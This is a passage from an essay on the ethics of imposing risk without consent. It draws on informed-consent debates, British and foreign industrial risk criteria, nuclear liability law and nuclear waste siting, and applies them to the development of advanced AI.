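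Wages and prices may look like better evidence of consent. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year if they are paid $1,000 more a year. An economist can infer that they value preventing one death among them at $10 million, and a regulator may use that figure to decide how much to spend on making a new factory safe. Philosophers including Douglas MacLean have asked whether consent shown in this way can justify decisions about risk.

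A worker who knew the danger and had other offers may well have consented to his job. But he has not agreed to live beside the new factory at the same rate, and his neighbour, who turned the job down, has not agreed to anything. Her refusal is not counted in the calculation. Poor people may also accept less money for the same danger because they need the money more, so a regulator who relied on local wages would put the lowest price on their consent.

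Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would have agreed if somebody had asked. Doctors rely on something like it when they stabilise, without waiting, a crash victim who arrives unconscious and alone. Steel describes a less urgent case, in which doctors happen to find a suspicious mass in Mr X, who has lost the capacity to decide and has no known family. At first they should wait and look for relatives, because people make different choices about cancer treatment. As the mass becomes more dangerous and the chance of consulting him or a relative fades, it becomes right to go ahead.

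Steel extends the comparison to communities whose government cannot speak for them. He would allow researchers to test reflective roof coatings that keep houses cooler, since hardly anyone opposes reducing heat stress. But research into empowering a stigmatised group may be so controversial that it needs the community's actual permission.

On this approach, hypothetical consent is most convincing when we cannot ask people in time, delay would harm them, and we can be confident of their answer. A company that says the public would welcome advanced AI if it understood the benefits might claim to meet the second condition, since Bostrom's case for the gamble implies that delay is harmful. But most of the public can be asked, and people disagree a great deal about how much danger to accept for the sake of progress, so we cannot be confident of their answer.

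Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have suggested that policy on some scientific questions should follow the decision that an informed public would make. Even a correct prediction of that decision would at most be evidence that the policy was good, and would not give anyone the standing to impose it.

### A veto for everyone

Hansson argued in 2006 that even if everyone is asked, informed consent does not carry over from medicine to projects that affect many people, because it involves a veto. If each person has a veto, as each patient does, almost no large project can go ahead. A procedure that gives people less than a veto, such as a consultation or a vote, is not informed consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes Hansson's reason, that such a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

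If a proposed factory has 10,000 neighbours, and each independently has only a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing, the probability that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005 per cent. Unanimity is even harder to reach for the whole world. If each of eight billion people had a one in a billion chance of refusing, the probability that all of them would agree would be about 0.03 per cent.

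Real decisions are not independent, since neighbours talk to each other. The factory's owner could also offer money to people who hesitate. But a veto gives each person a reason to hold out for more than the others received, and some people would refuse any sum.

Hansson had two other reasons. Engineers often do not know exactly whom a project will affect, and therefore whom to ask. A request for consent also presents people with a finished proposal. Hansson considered this the most important defect, because people should help develop the alternatives too. The factory's neighbours might prefer a process that needs no poisonous gas, but they cannot say so if they are asked only whether they accept the tank.

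In 2008, Jukka Varelius examined the objection about veto power and argued that informed consent with a veto can have some uses in collective decisions. This is plausible for small groups. If six families share a well and one wants to try a new chemical in it, each of the others could reasonably have a veto. It is much harder to defend a veto for every resident of a city that needs a new water supply.

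Sometimes it is impossible to give everyone a veto. Steel gives the example of a man who very slightly endangers a pedestrian if he drives somewhere, but who very slightly increases the chance that his floor collapses and kills the neighbour below if he stays in his flat. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour cannot both have a veto. Geoengineering may raise the same problem on a larger scale, if spraying would ruin some people's harvests and not spraying would leave others to die of heat.

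The first half of Hansson's dilemma has less force against a risk of global catastrophe. Letting one person stop a railway seems absurd, but it is much less absurd to let her stop a project with a 1 in 10 chance of killing her and everybody else, and perhaps such a project should not go ahead. A dying man whose only hope is a drug that advanced AI might discover could complain that her veto will kill him. She could answer that he is asking her to risk her life and her children's lives to save his.

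### Permission from a community

Steel thinks a community can give permission as a body even if some of its members refuse, and that in a democracy it already does so through the law. No pedestrian has a right to forbid a neighbour from driving, but the community can decide how people may drive. He concludes that researchers who obey the laws of a legitimate state already have the community's permission and need not obtain it again at a public meeting.

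Steel does not think a state must be a perfect democracy for its government to have authority over research. Every state contains marginalised groups, and if this cancelled a government's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxation, fire safety and air quality. He makes a narrow exception for states that are plainly abusive or indifferent towards a particular group. MacKay and Chakrabarti similarly argue in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* that, under certain conditions, investigators may conduct a government's policy experiments without participants' informed consent.

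This may be a good account of political authority, but calling such permission consent is misleading. *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that when "the people" choose a policy, some of them chose it and others chose a competing one, and that voters very rarely get to choose a particular policy separately. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* goes further and argues that democracies cannot be a means of giving consent at all.

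A woman who voted for the losing party and never had a vote on the factory next door cannot refuse the risk or withdraw from it. She may still have reason to accept the decision as binding. If so, the government has public authorisation, and its defenders need to show that the procedure was fair, not that she agreed. The same is true when a town votes to host a nuclear waste site and some residents vote against it.

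Häggström reaches a similar position on AI. He accepts that medical consent is poorly suited to projects on this scale, but does not conclude that companies may proceed without asking anyone. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

### Bystanders to a medical trial

Medical researchers have faced this problem directly, because a trial can endanger people who are not in it. In 2016 two US government research institutes received a proposal to infect volunteers with Zika virus for vaccine research. The volunteers could consent, but Zika spreads through sex and mosquito bites, and a woman who catches it during pregnancy can pass it to her fetus. In a registry of infected pregnant women in the United States and its territories, 6 per cent had infants with birth defects, as did 11 per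 cent of those exposed in the first three months. A study in Brazil found much higher rates.

*Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017) concluded that a risk to third parties is reasonable only if researchers can reduce it to "near-zero". Third parties generally do not know about the risk, cannot protect themselves from it and cannot consent to it. When researchers infect volunteers with malaria or dengue, they can isolate the volunteers until they test negative. With Zika, nobody knew how long isolation would have to last. Doctors had found the virus in semen 93 days after infection, while most challenge trials confine people for no more than ten days.

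Shah and colleagues considered enrolling only women, who seemed less likely to pass on Zika through sex and could decide about their own pregnancies. They were not certain that such precautions were compatible with good trial design. They held that a Zika trial could be ethical in principle but was not justified at the time, partly because it could endanger third parties and partly because it was unclear whether it would speed up a vaccine.

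Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, Risks, and Consent*, objects that such a low limit takes no account of what a trial might achieve. The later history of the Zika proposal illustrates her point. Within a year, according to *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, outbreaks had become so few and unpredictable that an ordinary vaccine trial would have been extremely difficult. This removed the earlier doubt about the value of infecting volunteers, but under the near-zero standard the greater value would not justify any additional risk to a volunteer's partner, because the limit would be the same for a vaccine that could spare thousands of children brain damage as for a slightly better cold remedy.

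A looser limit, the ordinary life standard, allows researchers to expose bystanders to risks no greater than those of everyday life. Several countries have a similar rule for research on children. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* objects that this would seem to permit enormous risks to children in war zones, whose daily lives are already dangerous. The South African Medical Research Council therefore refers to daily life in a stable society. This answers the objection about war zones, but the fact that people already face one danger does not explain why somebody may add another of the same size. Frowe also rejects the ordinary life standard.

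Her own proposal is to weigh the risk to bystanders against the expected benefits. She argues that we may sometimes expose a person to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others without that person's consent. In her view, we typically need consent from participants because a trial risks harming them by using them. An infected volunteer provides data, but a partner who catches the virus does not, and the trial would have gone just as well if that partner had lived in another city.

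On Frowe's account, most people threatened by a dangerous new technology are also bystanders, so their lack of consent does not by itself make the technology wrong. But somebody still has to judge how much benefit justifies how much danger to people who never agreed, and a developer who hopes to profit has a conflict of interest in making that judgment.

### People who cannot answer

Young children cannot give valid consent, so their parents decide for them. But *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* treats parental permission as only part of the justification for enrolling a child in a trial, since the risks must also be reasonable in relation to the knowledge researchers hope to gain. A parent's willingness to risk their own life on a new technology is not enough to justify risking their child's.

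People abroad can give or refuse consent, but often nobody is obliged to ask them. On Steel's argument, a democratic state has the authority to speak for its own members, who can vote and campaign to change its laws. A law passed in Washington does not express the permission of people in Lagos. Steel acknowledges that "the people affected by medical research", taken literally, plausibly includes nearly everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, and that it is unclear how researchers could engage them all.

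Future generations cannot say whether they consent. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate over whether future people consent, or may be presumed to consent, rests on philosophical confusion, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that children would inherit.

If he is right, neither side in a dispute about long-lasting risks can base its case on whether future people consent. A developer cannot claim the agreement of people who will be born in 2200, and a critic cannot object merely that these people have not agreed, because they have not agreed to the alternatives either. We can still ask whether we are treating them fairly, but that is a question about justification rather than consent.

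### Does using AI count as agreeing to it?

Some say that people have already consented to the development of AI by using it, a claim that the journalist Sigal Samuel discussed in Vox in 2024. The claim has some merit, because many customers sign up freely and some know that the companies are working on more powerful models. If enough customers objected and stopped paying, the companies would have less money for development.

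But a customer's agreement is much weaker than a patient's. She accepts the terms for a product that exists today, while the catastrophe people fear would probably come from a model nobody has built yet. She may know little about that danger, and her employer may require her to use the product. Most importantly, a patient can avoid the risk of an operation by declining it, but a customer who cancels her subscription is in almost as much danger as before. She may therefore use the product and still wish that nobody had built it, just as someone who voted against a motorway may drive on it once it opens.

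Häggström compares the release of a new AI model to a taxi ride. As the taxi approaches a bridge that has begun to lift, the driver asks the passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers chose the taxi and are paying for it, but they did not agree to the jump when they got in, so the driver has to ask.

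Even a customer who did agree to the risk could agree only for herself. Air passengers who buy tickets do not consent on behalf of a farmer under the flight path. Similarly, a global catastrophe caused by AI would kill people who have never used a chatbot as well as those who subscribe to one. Opinion polls can include non-users, so they are better evidence than sales of what the public wants, but answering a poll is not giving consent either.

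## On what authority do regulators accept industrial risk for the public?

People who live beside a British nuclear power station have not consented to it in the way a patient consents to treatment. The station still operates lawfully, and they bear the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. Parliament gives a regulator the authority to accept that risk on their behalf, and the regulator passes this authority to the operating company through a licence.

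In the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Parliament made whoever controls a work activity responsible for the safety of workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act put no figure on the risk that could remain. Parliament chose a commission to administer the Act, with members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public, and the commission appointed the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to enforce the law. Nuclear power also required a licence. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE wrote for the general public, explains that a company could not start building a reactor until HSE's nuclear inspectors were satisfied that the design was safe and gave the company a site licence.

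The licence leaves responsibility with the company, which must write a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough. The company needs the inspectors' consent before certain steps, such as restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown, and the inspectors can direct the company to do whatever they think necessary. If a neighbour asks why she has to live with the risk, the company can cite its licence, the inspector can cite the Act, and her Member of Parliament can cite her right to vote.

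Parliament has since moved nuclear licensing to a separate body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), established in 2014 according to the UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation Post Implementation Review 2022* (2022). HSE still oversees chemical plants and most other industry. Under the older arrangement, HSE made licensing decisions without interference from government departments or the industry, unless a minister formally directed it in a specific matter. This independence protects the neighbours from a minister who is eager for the electricity, but it also gives their votes less influence over the decision.

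### Tolerable but not acceptable

Until the 1980s, regulators and engineers seldom discussed with the public how much risk they allowed. HSE recalled that many experts thought the figures were too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to understand. Some said openly that a public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, reported in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

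HSE did so in 1988. It published the comments it received, and revised the text in 1992 after Michael Barnes had examined it closely in another inquiry, this one into a reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

HSE distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. By its definition, to tolerate a risk is to live with it for certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. To accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". For example, a family near a refinery may tolerate the danger because the town needs the fuel and the jobs, but still want the company to fit a better valve. They would have no reason to ask for the valve if they accepted the risk.

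When HSE extended its approach from nuclear power to all industries, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it added that a tolerable risk need not be one that everybody would agree to without reservation, only one that "society as a whole" was willing to live with. But a family who are not willing to live with the risk are exposed to it as much as anyone else. A regulator that licenses a plant at a tolerable risk has still accepted that risk for them, even if it says the risk is only being tolerated.

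### Where the British figures came from

HSE divides risks into three regions and has set numerical boundaries between them for the risk of death. It rules out an activity in the top region whatever its benefits, unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the middle region, the company may proceed if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually require the company to reduce it further.

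| Criterion | Yearly chance | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
| Limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the chance of dying in traffic |
| Broadly acceptable, for anyone | 1 in 1 million | About the chance of electrocution at home |
| Limit for one accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | The risk from industry at Canvey Island, on the Thames |

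The limits on individual risk are based on what people already put up with. This is weak support, because people put up with many risks they would rather not face. It is weakest for the public's limit. HSE set that limit ten times lower than the workers' limit, without explaining why it chose ten, and then observed that the result matched the risk from traffic. But most people who face that risk also use the roads. Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for anyone near the Hinkley Point reactor. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry generally.

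The figure for large accidents has more authority behind it, because it derives from a risk that elected politicians examined and accepted. HSE had studied the installations at Canvey Island and the danger they posed to people nearby. Parliament discussed its reports, and after the sites were improved, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then went further and turned this judgment about one place into a criterion for major industrial sites in general.

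HSE's two accounts of the risk at Canvey are also hard to reconcile. In the 1992 revision, it put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. In 2001, it gave the same chance for an accident with 50 or more deaths. Casualties can include the injured, so the figures may not contradict each other, but they clearly do not measure the same thing.

HSE calls the figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It needed some latitude because, by its own estimates in the 2000s, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard installations exceeded the criterion for large accidents. HSE wrote the 2001 text to explain its own decisions and told companies that the text was not guidance for them. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues nevertheless find, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, that industry uses it widely.

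### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industry does much better than they require. Regulation therefore depends mostly on the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The meaning of this duty comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave a precaution out only by proving that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

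Suppose a chemical company has 2,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident at the plant. A new valve would reduce that risk to 1 in 100,000, preventing 0.08 expected deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so the valve is worth £80,000 a year. If it costs £70,000 a year, the company must fit it. If it costs £160,000, the company should probably still fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If it costs £8 million, the company is allowed to leave it out, and the neighbours bear the remaining risk.

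The law does not fix a multiple between these cases. HSE expects a company to spend proportionately more when the risk is close to the limit, and does not allow it to plead that it cannot afford a precaution. In most cases nobody does the calculation, because inspectors start from established good practice and assume that whoever settled it struck the right balance.

The scheme combines ideas about rights and aggregation that philosophers usually keep apart. The upper limit works like a right, since a neighbour whose risk exceeds it has a complaint that benefits to other people cannot ordinarily outweigh. Below the limit, HSE adds up costs and benefits but deliberately gives extra weight to safety. The £1 million figure came from the appraisal of road safety schemes and reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk. A neighbour could object that she never agreed to that price,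 just as she could object to a figure based on other people's wages.

### Criteria abroad

The Dutch government adopted a formula for large accidents. The yearly chance that a hazardous site kills N or more people should be no higher than one thousandth divided by N squared. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the expected number of deaths allowed falls as the accident grows. This makes the formula more cautious about disasters than a plain count of expected deaths would be.

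Dutch officials first treated the line as a limit and later as a guide value, which a local authority could exceed if it publicly justified doing so. Since 2024 a new planning law has shifted the emphasis to mapped zones around hazardous sites. For individuals, the Dutch set a firm limit of 1 in 1 million a year at homes near these sites. This is a hundred times stricter than the British limit, although a British company below that limit must still look for further precautions.

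In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued safety goals for nuclear power. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. At the death rates of the time, the goals came to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

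The Commission also said that the societal risk should be no greater than that of generating electricity by competing means, but it measured success by the two figures for individual risk. It therefore set no limits that vary with the size of an accident. The goals guide the Commission's rules but do not bind plants directly. The statute requires "adequate protection" and leaves the Commission to define that term. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to rewrite its regulations and reconsider the model behind its radiation limits.

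### Eight billion deaths

None of these bodies had the whole human population in mind, but extending their criteria that far can show where they break down. The British criterion is a single point, so extending it requires an assumption about how the permitted chance falls as deaths rise. HSE leaves the method to other publications. A common choice is a slope of minus one, which means that ten times as many deaths must be a tenth as likely.

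| Deaths in one event | British point, slope of minus one | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion a year | 1.6 in 10²³ a year |

The British figure for everyone alive, roughly 1 in a trillion, equals one such event in a period nearly sixty times the age of the universe. The Dutch figure is almost a hundred billion times smaller.

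Regulators did not set either standard with global catastrophe in mind. HSE based its criterion on people living near some industrial sites, and warned that it might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. The world's population of eight billion is 160 million times the 50 deaths in that criterion. The Dutch wrote their line for accidents that kill people near a factory or a chemical store. Officials in both countries also assumed that most of society would survive to rescue the injured, hold an inquiry and change the rules.

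Nobody could show that an activity met such a figure, either. For computer systems that protect reactors, HSE would not accept a claimed failure rate below about one in 10,000 demands, because nobody could test the software thoroughly enough. An analyst who calculated a yearly risk of 1 in a trillion would have far more reason to suspect a mistake than to rely on the result. The comparison with natural disasters, which HSE thought a useful feature of such curves, also fails, because an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes perhaps once in 100 million years, a risk already far above both lines.

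The exercise is more informative when the risk is large. If we extend the British line down to a single death, it reaches 1 in 100 a year. A project with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing everybody would therefore carry the risk that the line allows for killing one person. No plausible change of slope would make the line allow such a project, since even a slope of zero, which treats 50 deaths and eight billion alike, gives a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

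The limit on individual risk is a much worse guide. Suppose an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone alive. Nobody's individual risk exceeds the British limit for the public, yet the expected number of deaths is 800,000 a year. HSE's limit reasonably protects someone who lives near one dangerous plant, because few other people face the same risk. It was never meant to limit shared disasters. HSE wrote that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. A regulator who took that seriously would not look for a numerical limit on the risk of such consequences.

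### Informing and consulting the neighbours

European law gives people near chemical sites information and a chance to object, which a numerical limit does not. The current law, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, is named after an Italian town where an accident at a chemical plant in 1976 spread dioxin over the surrounding area. It requires that the public have permanent access to basic information about each site. For the most hazardous sites, everyone likely to be affected by a major accident must also receive clear instructions on what to do if one happens, at least every five years and without having to ask.

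The directive also requires authorities to give the public concerned an early opportunity to comment on a new site, a significant change to an existing one, or new development nearby that could increase the danger. Authorities must take the comments into account, and people can challenge certain failures in court. With such consultation, the neighbours in Hansson's gas leak might have known to close their windows.

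But an authority can read every objection, give its reasons and still approve the plant. The people consulted are mostly those near the site. The directive also does not cover radiation hazards from nuclear plants. Some governments looking for a nuclear waste site have gone further and let a community refuse to host it.

### A ceiling on compensation

Congress limited the compensation that people living near American reactors could receive after an accident. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could bankrupt the owner. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which the government would provide $500 million. In the same year, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. The capped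 sum would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage, with nothing left for deaths or injuries.

The Supreme Court considered the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near two nuclear stations that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina argued that Congress had taken away their right to full compensation. A trial judge agreed, holding that the Act deprived them of due process and unfairly made accident victims pay for a benefit that went to society as a whole.

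The Supreme Court reversed his decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress had a rational purpose in encouraging private companies to develop nuclear power, and that any ceiling would be arbitrary to some degree. In exchange for the cap, victims would have an assured fund and would not have to prove negligence after a serious accident. Congress had also promised to take whatever further action it thought necessary if losses exceeded the cap. Without the Act, victims might have won a judgment against a company that could not pay.

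This is a fair point, since a right to sue a bankrupt company is worth little. But the promise of further help left the decision to a future Congress. In ruling that the residents could sue, the Court also accepted the trial judge's finding that Duke Power would probably not have completed the stations without the cap. The company's investors were unwilling to bear the full financial risk of an accident, and Congress moved part of it to people who could not refuse it. The judgment settles that Congress had the constitutional authority to do this, but not whether it treated the residents justly. On Nozick's view, it treated them unjustly because it did not guarantee full compensation.

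Congress has since raised the cap to about $16 billion, most of it from the reactors' owners, and extended the system to 2065.

### Whose judgement?

Critics of risk regulation have long complained that experts make moral choices and present them as technical findings. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that value judgements enter risk assessment at every stage, including the choice of which harms to count and whether to presume that an unproven danger is absent. That presumption affects whether a mistake is more likely to cost the producer money or harm the public's health. She thought that under uncertainty the public should have the benefit of the doubt, and that the people exposed should help judge between rival assessments.

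Britain's figures partly support her view. HSE could not have determined by measurement that it should divide the workers' limit by ten, or count a death from cancer as worth twice as much to prevent as a death on the road, as it did in 2001. Another example is the test that ONR applies to the population around a proposed reactor, described in *Too Close To Home* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Analysts weight the number of people in each ring and segment out to 30 kilometres by the dose they might receive, then compare the result with what a uniform density would give. For any one segment, that density is 5,000 people per square kilometre. The arithmetic is exact, but somebody chose the figure of 5,000, and the briefing calls such choices "inherently political and philosophical".

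The sociologist Brian Wynne made a related complaint in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), a study of the inquiry into a nuclear reprocessing plant at Windscale in Cumbria. In his view, the inquiry treated a dispute about what kind of society people wanted as a factual one that experts could settle. He later studied Cumbrian sheep farmers whose land caught fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Government scientists told them that restrictions on selling their sheep would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the peaty soils of the hills, grass kept absorbing it. The farmers had good reason to distrust the official assurances, and Wynne thought it wrong to blame such distrust on ignorance.

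In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to AI companies setting their own risk thresholds, and cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Yet he went beyond that role himself by recommending an upper limit for nuclear power, an annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, the same figure that HSE later chose.

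Regulators can reply that HSE itself wrote that judgements about whether a risk is tolerable "are not matters for experts alone", and that Parliament and the public had to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its dangers. Someone has to propose a figure, and Parliament cannot vote on every technical detail. Once HSE had published its limits, people could challenge them, as Barnes did with partial success. In 2001, HSE accepted that it might have to treat a risk as intolerable if the public did, even when experts thought the precautions adequate. It cited the ban on employing people under 18 in certain work with lead, which it had kept partly because consultation showed continuing public concern.

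This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one to the charge that HSE usurped a political choice. Parliament could overrule HSE's figures, but its failure to do so is little evidence of approval, because a neighbour who thinks a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high will not find a party that campaigns on it.

People who think regulators are too cautious have recently made the same argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton for the British government, recommended in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that ministers, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. Fingleton wanted to build reactors faster and more cheaply, which was not Shrader-Frechette's aim, but he agreed with her that the standard is not purely technical.

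The UK government replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*, which left HSE's framework and the legal dose limits unchanged. The government objected to their use in the nuclear sector, where ONR's guidance gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a site, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to give ONR a statutory objective of furthering growth, climate and national security goals. Although it had said that elected politicians should set the standard, it asked a panel of independent experts to define "tolerable" and related terms for nuclear sites.

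The changes bring the regulator closer to ministers. ONR (2026) announced that its sponsorship was due to pass on 1 August 2026 from the work and pensions department to the energy department, which wants more reactors. The regulator decides how much danger the neighbours must bear, and it will now also have a duty to advance the projects that endanger them. Barristers expect, in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, that some risks that might now stop a licence application could come to count as acceptable. A defender can say that voters chose this government and may hold it to account.

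The neighbours have had only a small part in this. Government, regulators and industry drew up nine principles for applying ALARP, according to ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). The public had eight weeks to comment on a revision of the principles that inspectors use to judge safety cases, according to nuclear-news's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

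By the end of September, only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway and some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, according to an analysis reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). The government still meant to finish by the end of 2027, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026), published in November. If the government keeps its promise on gross disproportion, Members of Parliament will vote on how far the cost of a precaution must exceed its benefit before a nuclear company may leave it out. Judges and inspectors have decided this case by case since 1949.

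## What happened when communities were asked to host nuclear waste?

Several governments have given people living near a proposed burial site for nuclear waste the right to refuse it, a right that people living near British nuclear plants do not have. Spent reactor fuel can stay radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years, and the usual plan is to seal it in metal canisters and bury them a few hundred metres down in stable rock. The people living above that rock take on a risk for everyone who used the electricity.

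| Place | Who could refuse | Until when | What the host was offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The governor or legislature, unless Congress overrode them | 60 days after the President recommended the site | $10 million a year, then $20 million once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object |
| Eurajoki, Finland | The municipal council | The government's decision in principle, in 2000 | Property tax, the lease of a manor house and a loan for an old people's home |
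| Östhammar, Sweden | The municipal council, with a narrow exception | The government's decision on the permit, in 2022 | A quarter of a fund of 1.5 to 2 billion kronor |
| Ignace area, Canada | The town council and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | For the town, a binding hosting agreement; the Nation has still to give its final answer | C$170 million for the town over about 80 years |
| Cumbria, England | Two borough councils and the county council | The start of underground construction | Benefits that the government had not yet specified |

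### Nevada's objection

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the Department of Energy to compare sites on their technical merits. By 1986 the department had narrowed its search for a first repository to Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and had stopped looking for a second one in the eastern half of the country, where most of the reactors are. Congress ended the comparison in December 1987 and directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas.

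There were practical arguments for this. Studying three sites at once was very expensive, and Yucca Mountain was dry, remote and next to land where the government had tested nuclear weapons. But the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, and Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". Nevada had no reactors, and Brookings' *The enduring dilemma of managing American high-level nuclear waste* recounts the state's complaint that Congress had singled it out to solve a problem it had not caused.

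Under the U.S. Code, Nevada's governor or legislature could stop the project by sending Congress a notice of disapproval, unless Congress passed a resolution approving the site. President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain on 15 February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn disapproved on 8 April. The House voted to override him in May. The Senate did so by voice vote on 9 July, after voting 60 to 39 to take the matter up, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Bush signed the resolution on 23 July, fifteen weeks after Guinn's disapproval.

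The procedure gave Nevada some power, since its refusal would have stood if Congress had done nothing for 90 days of its session. But Congress had picked Nevada in 1987, and it also decided whether the refusal counted. The offer of money was similarly flawed, because Nevada could have the payments only if it gave up its right to disapprove. Nevada never took them.

The Department of Energy applied for a licence for Yucca Mountain in 2008. Two years later President Obama's administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding the work. By then Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, was Senate majority leader. The government had spent over $15 billion on the site. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $12.04 million for 2026 to oversee the national waste fund, including guarding Yucca Mountain. Nevada avoided the waste because it had gained power in Washington, and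 a state without a senator in Reid's position might well have received it.

### Councils that could say no

Under Finland's nuclear law, the government cannot give a nuclear facility approval in principle unless the council of the proposed host municipality has first supported it. Posiva, the company that the country's nuclear utilities set up to bury their waste, studied four places in detail and chose Eurajoki, on the west coast, which already had two reactors. The council there had opposed disposal until 1994, but in January 2000 it voted 20 to 7 in favour.

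Parliament ratified the government's decision in 2001, and the council has had no veto since. According to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*, the decision required Posiva to confirm its findings at the depth where the waste would lie, and the company's tunnel did not reach that depth until 2010. The council had already given up its veto by then, so if the rock had proved doubtful, the people of Eurajoki would have depended on the safety regulator to stop the project.

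The rock at the site was judged suitable. The Finnish government granted an operating licence for a permanent nuclear waste repository in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). Posiva still has to finish its tests and has given no opening date. The regulator must make a separate decision before any burial starts, as Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) reports.

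Sweden's nuclear fuel company, SKB, left the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå after their voters rejected further studies in 1995 and 1997. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. Both municipalities already had nuclear power stations. Swedish law requires the municipal council's approval, but lets the government override a refusal if the project is exceptionally important to the country and no suitable site is available elsewhere. The government has never had to use this exception for a repository.

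Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favour of the repository in October 2020, more than nine years after SKB had applied for its permits. By then, an environmental court had questioned whether the copper canisters would resist corrosion, and SKB had supplied more evidence. The councillors therefore knew much more when they voted than Eurajoki's had. SKB began construction in January 2025 and expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s.

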